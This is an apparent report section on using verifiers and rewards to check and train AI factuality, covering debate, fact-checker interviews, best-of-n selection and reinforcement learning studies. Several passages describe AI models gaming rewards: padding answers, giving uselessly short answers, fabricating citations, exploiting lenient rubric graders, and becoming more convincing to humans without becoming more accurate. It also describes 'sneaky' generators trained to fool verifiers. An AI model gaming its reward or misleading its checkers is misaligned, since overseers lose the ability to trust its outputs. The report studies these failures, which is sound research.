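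People's existing beliefs also affect how much a debate helps them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately with debate than with a single adviser, and that those with mainstream beliefs benefited most. With debate, human judges were 70.1% accurate, compared with 78.5% for models instructed to imitate people with various backgrounds and beliefs. Combining several people's verdicts may help. When Carro and colleagues weighted votes by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% after a debate. Discussing the debate gave people no further benefit.

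Two copies of the same model also have the same blind spots, so if both learned a false claim, the debater arguing against it may have no accurate rebuttal. A source who disputes a magazine's claim was often present at the event or has the documents. The closest equivalent for a model would be an opponent that searches for sources the generator didn't use and gives the judge links to open.

### How fact-checkers use AI in 2026

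Professional fact-checkers use AI mostly for tasks that lead up to a verdict. In interviews for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026), 29 fact-checkers reported using it to transcribe recordings, summarise documents, gather evidence and find out whether someone had already checked a claim. Full Fact has built software that scans news and social media for claims worth checking and matches them with earlier fact-checks. Mistakes at this stage do less harm than a wrong verdict. A person still investigates the claims the software finds, and a claim it misses goes unchecked, as most claims would without the software.

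The fact-checkers were more wary of letting AI write Community Notes on X. The platform introduced AI note writers in June 2025, but a note still appears only if users who usually rate notes differently agree that it is helpful. The fact-checkers thought AI could draft notes quickly, combine points from several contributors and find existing fact-checks. But they worried about invented sources, bias and ignorance of local politics and language, partly because they had seen such errors in their own work with AI. Many said AI shouldn't publish notes without a person's approval.

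Fact-checkers have a stake in this question because Meta ended its partnerships with them in the United States and adopted a system like Community Notes instead. Even so, most didn't reject such systems. They thought volunteers could handle simple claims, and some watched the notes for early signs of a spreading rumour. Their main complaints were that notes on contested subjects often appear too late or never, and that nobody can tell who wrote them or what standards apply.

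Bozkurt and colleagues propose that AI sort the posts that users report, volunteers write notes on the simpler ones with AI's help, and professionals investigate complex or high-stakes claims. Under this proposal, a claim that could do serious harm would go to a professional even if the model's confidence in its verdict was high, whereas the Google DeepMind system passed cases to people only when the model's confidence was low. The proposal is untested, and because AI does the first sorting, a dangerous claim that it misclassifies as trivial might never reach a professional.

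## Training and selecting outputs to pass a check

Besides sending a verifier's verdicts to an editor, which leaves the text unchanged, developers use them to choose which of several drafts a reader will see or to train the generator. Selection and training both favour whatever the verifier accepts, including the errors it misses.

### Choosing among drafts

Suppose a model answers a question 100 times. Fifty drafts are right, 40 are plainly wrong, and 10 are wrong but convincing. The verifier accepts the right drafts and the convincing wrong ones, so 10 of the 60 accepted drafts, or 17%, are false. If a system writes several drafts and returns a random accepted one, writing more drafts makes it more likely that at least one is accepted, but 17% of the answers it returns will still be false.

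Many systems instead return the draft with the highest verifier score, as *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) notes. If convincing errors score slightly higher than right answers, perhaps because they sound more certain, a single convincing error among the drafts will beat every right answer.

| Drafts written | Chance that none is accepted | False answers, random accepted draft | False answers, highest score |
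|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 16% | 17% | 23% |
| 5 | 1% | 17% | 41% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 17% | 65% |
| 20 | under 0.1% | 17% | 88% |

If the convincing errors scored slightly lower than the right answers, generating more drafts would improve the results. The outcome depends on how the verifier ranks the drafts it scores highest, which its overall accuracy doesn't measure.

When a question is harder, a larger share of the accepted drafts is also false. The verifier in the example accepts 10 of the 50 wrong drafts, or 20%. If only 5 drafts in 100 were right, it would accept those 5 and 19 of the 95 wrong ones, so 79% of the accepted drafts would be false. A system that retries until a draft passes would need about four attempts on this question and fewer than two on the easier one. A pass after many failures therefore deserves less trust than a pass on the first attempt.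 *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports this pattern for mathematical problems. Stroebl and colleagues found it in computer programs, and add that the best number of attempts is zero if a false pass does enough harm.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured how a verifier's errors affect the accuracy of the answers it selects. A small model wrote 32 answers to each of 512 school maths problems, and about 21% of the answers were right. Using a perfect verifier to choose an answer to each problem raised accuracy to 77%. Reversing a random 10% of the verdicts lowered accuracy to 53%, and reversing 30% lowered it to 29%. Choosing the most common answer, without a verifier, gave 46%.

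### Rewards for factual accuracy

In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes several answers to a question, a program gives each one a score, called the *reward*, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like those with high rewards. Training therefore changes the mix of answers the model writes, whereas selection only picks among them. If convincing wrong answers score as high as right ones, training can remove the plainly wrong answers and still leave the convincing errors.

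Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters this way at Meta. They used VeriScore to count supported claims, and their reward was

$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu W$$

where *F* is the number of supported claims, *T* is the total number of claims, and *W* is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to the original model's answer and 0 otherwise. The weights *λ* and *μ* set how much detail and relevance count.

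The first term alone can favour short answers. An answer with five claims, all supported, scores 5/6, or 0.83, while a more detailed answer with 40 supported claims out of 50 scores 40/51, or 0.78. Rewarding detail led to a different shortcut, padding answers with loosely related facts. When asked who Leon Wildes was, one early version replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

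| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Answers GPT-4o preferred to the original model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

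The reward for precision and detail produced the most accurate answers, but GPT-4o rated them lowest. Chen and colleagues trained their main model with a reward for precision and relevance instead, which raised the share of supported claims by 23 percentage points.

The researchers trained with Llama models as verifier and judge, and the gain held when they evaluated with VeriScore's original models and GPT-4o. But both versions of VeriScore extract claims and compare them with search results, so they could make the same mistakes. Because of the cost, no person checked the answers. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026) examined a reward called FactGRPO, which appears to be the Meta recipe, and found that the reward still rose when answers included more true claims that didn't address the question.

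An all-or-nothing reward discourages padding. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave an answer 1 if a verifier found no contradiction between it and retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. An extra true claim adds nothing to the reward, and every extra claim risks losing all of it. In biographies by Qwen3-8B, scored by a different model from the training verifier, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, went from 54.7 to 53.9. Training the same model on VeriScore's precision lowered it to 42.2. But when the researchers loosened the constraint that kept the trained model close to the original, it exploited the all-or-nothing reward by writing answers too short to be useful.

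In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a direct reward for covering what the question asks for. Other models wrote a checklist of key points for each question. The combined reward gave 50% of the weight to whether every sentence was supported, 40% to the checklist and 10% to a judge's preference.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B: fully supported answers | Qwen3-4B: coverage score | DeepSeek 8B: fully supported answers | DeepSeek 8B: coverage score |
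|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21% | 0.46 | 21% | 0.36 |
| Support only | 41% | 0.33 | 51% | 0.16 |
| Checklist only | 10% | 0.55 | 15% | 0.53 |
| Mixed | 27% | 0.50 | 38% | 0.46 |

The mixed reward improved both measures on average for both models. When the generator had a document to work from, two judge models from different companies also rated support as improved, but both followed the same instructions as the training judge, and no human checked the results. However, the share of fully supported answers fell from about 10% to zero when Qwen wrote biographies from memory.

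### Scoring with a verifier the model was not trained on

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports a more demanding comparison. *Reward hacking* means earning a high reward while doing worse at what the reward is supposed to measure. The researchers trained a model on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking its answers against lists of criteria. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the same answers.

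For about 10% of the medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini credited the original model's answer with meeting the criterion when most of the panel disagreed. The researchers then tracked the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly credited during training. The three panel members unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits at the start of training and 65% by the end. Testing the verifier only on the original model's answers would not have revealed this rise. With a stronger verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

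Even the stronger verifier couldn't make up for gaps in the criteria. Judges who used the lists of criteria preferred the trained model, but judges without them preferred the original, and the model's answers had become less factually correct and less concise after training.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compared lenient verifiers with an exact one. Training against the exact verifier raised a model's true score from 0.73 to 0.87. Training against a lenient one lowered it to 0.67, although the score that verifier gave the model reached 0.94.

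*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that training can work even when such a verifier makes many mistakes. It doesn't identify which mistakes do harm. Random mistakes may partly cancel out over thousands of answers, but if the verifier always accepts the same kind of error, training rewards the generator for making it.

Some faults persist because the reward never measures them. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) found that training search agents to give correct answers made no measurable difference to how often they cited a source for a statement that had come from elsewhere.

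Rewards might also encourage fabricated citations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared open models before and after the later stages of training and found that fabrication rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. A scoring model given only surface features, such as the number of citations, scored the later models' answers higher 86% of the time. Naboulsi considers reward hacking possible but unproven, since models that have learned to follow instructions would also supply more citations when asked. Proving it would require changing the reward during training.

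### When people supply the reward

Companies also train models on human approval, usually through a *reward model* that learns to predict it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes errors harder to detect. People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge either a computer program or an answer to a question about a story. After training, the models were more convincing but no more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the story questions and 18.3% for the programs.

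In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems with the experiment. The code had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model was never given the stories at all, so it could only reward answers that sounded right. When they supplied the full stories and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking.

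Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the original settings and did not repeat the human study. Shortened stories also can't fully explain the original result, because the newer model showed no reward hacking even when they cut the stories again. The 2024 figures are therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, but they fit what we would expect when neither the generator nor the verifier has the source.

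A human study from November 2026, *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* by Pang, Ye and colleagues, found a smaller effect. They trained a model to answer questions about images, rewarding only correct answers, and its accuracy rose from 61% to 77%. Ten people then judged incorrect descriptions that the model had written before and after training, without knowing which were which. They spotted 70% of the original model's errors but only 60% of the trained model's. Training may have removed more of the obvious errors, much as repeated checks do.

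Training can make errors harder to spot and still reduce the number that people miss. If both sets of figures applied to the same task, people would miss errors in about 12% of the original model's answers and 9% of the trained model's, because the trained model makes far fewer errors.

Pang and colleagues also tried a reward that penalised mistakes more heavily on questions that people had found hard to judge. Accuracy reached 79%, and people spotted 77% of the remaining errors. By the same rough calculation, about 5% of answers would contain unnoticed errors. The study covered one small model and short image descriptions, so results could differ for long factual reports.

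### Training answers to be easier to check

Researchers can also make ease of checking part of the reward. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI by repeating three kinds of training:

1. They trained a small verifier to predict whether a solution was correct.
2. They trained a "helpful" generator to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted.
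3. They trained a "sneaky" generator to write wrong solutions that it accepted, which gave the next verifier harder errors to learn from.

The verifier became harder to fool during training. People working under time pressure also became more accurate at checking the helpful generator's solutions, even though training had used only small models as verifiers. They became less accurate at checking the sneaky generator's solutions. Training against a verifier can therefore make answers easier or harder to check, depending on whether the reward also requires them to be correct.

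The method is limited because the researchers had to know which solutions were correct. Factual claims also need outside evidence, unlike step-by-step solutions, so the closest equivalent for a report might be a reward for quoting enough of a source to support each claim.

Making solutions checkable can also lower accuracy, a drop researchers call the *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids it by having one model solve the problem and training a second to rewrite the solution in a checkable form. The rewritten solutions seemed clearer, with no loss of accuracy, but the paper leaves a human study for future work.

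### Writers who know their checker

Writers adapt to checkers too. A writer who expects to be asked for the source of every fact may keep better notes and footnote the draft, which makes errors easier to find. But Relotius learned which claims his checker would accept on trust and filled his articles with them.

But Relotius knew that he was inventing scenes, whereas training can reinforce a model's false claim even if the model doesn't know that the claim is false or that a verifier exists. Relotius also got less feedback. He wrote about 60 articles, while the Meta team scored nearly 16,000 answers in one training run, enough for even a slight bias in the verifier to affect what the model writes. In most of these experiments, the verifier followed the same procedure throughout, while a suspicious magazine checker can call someone the writer has never mentioned.
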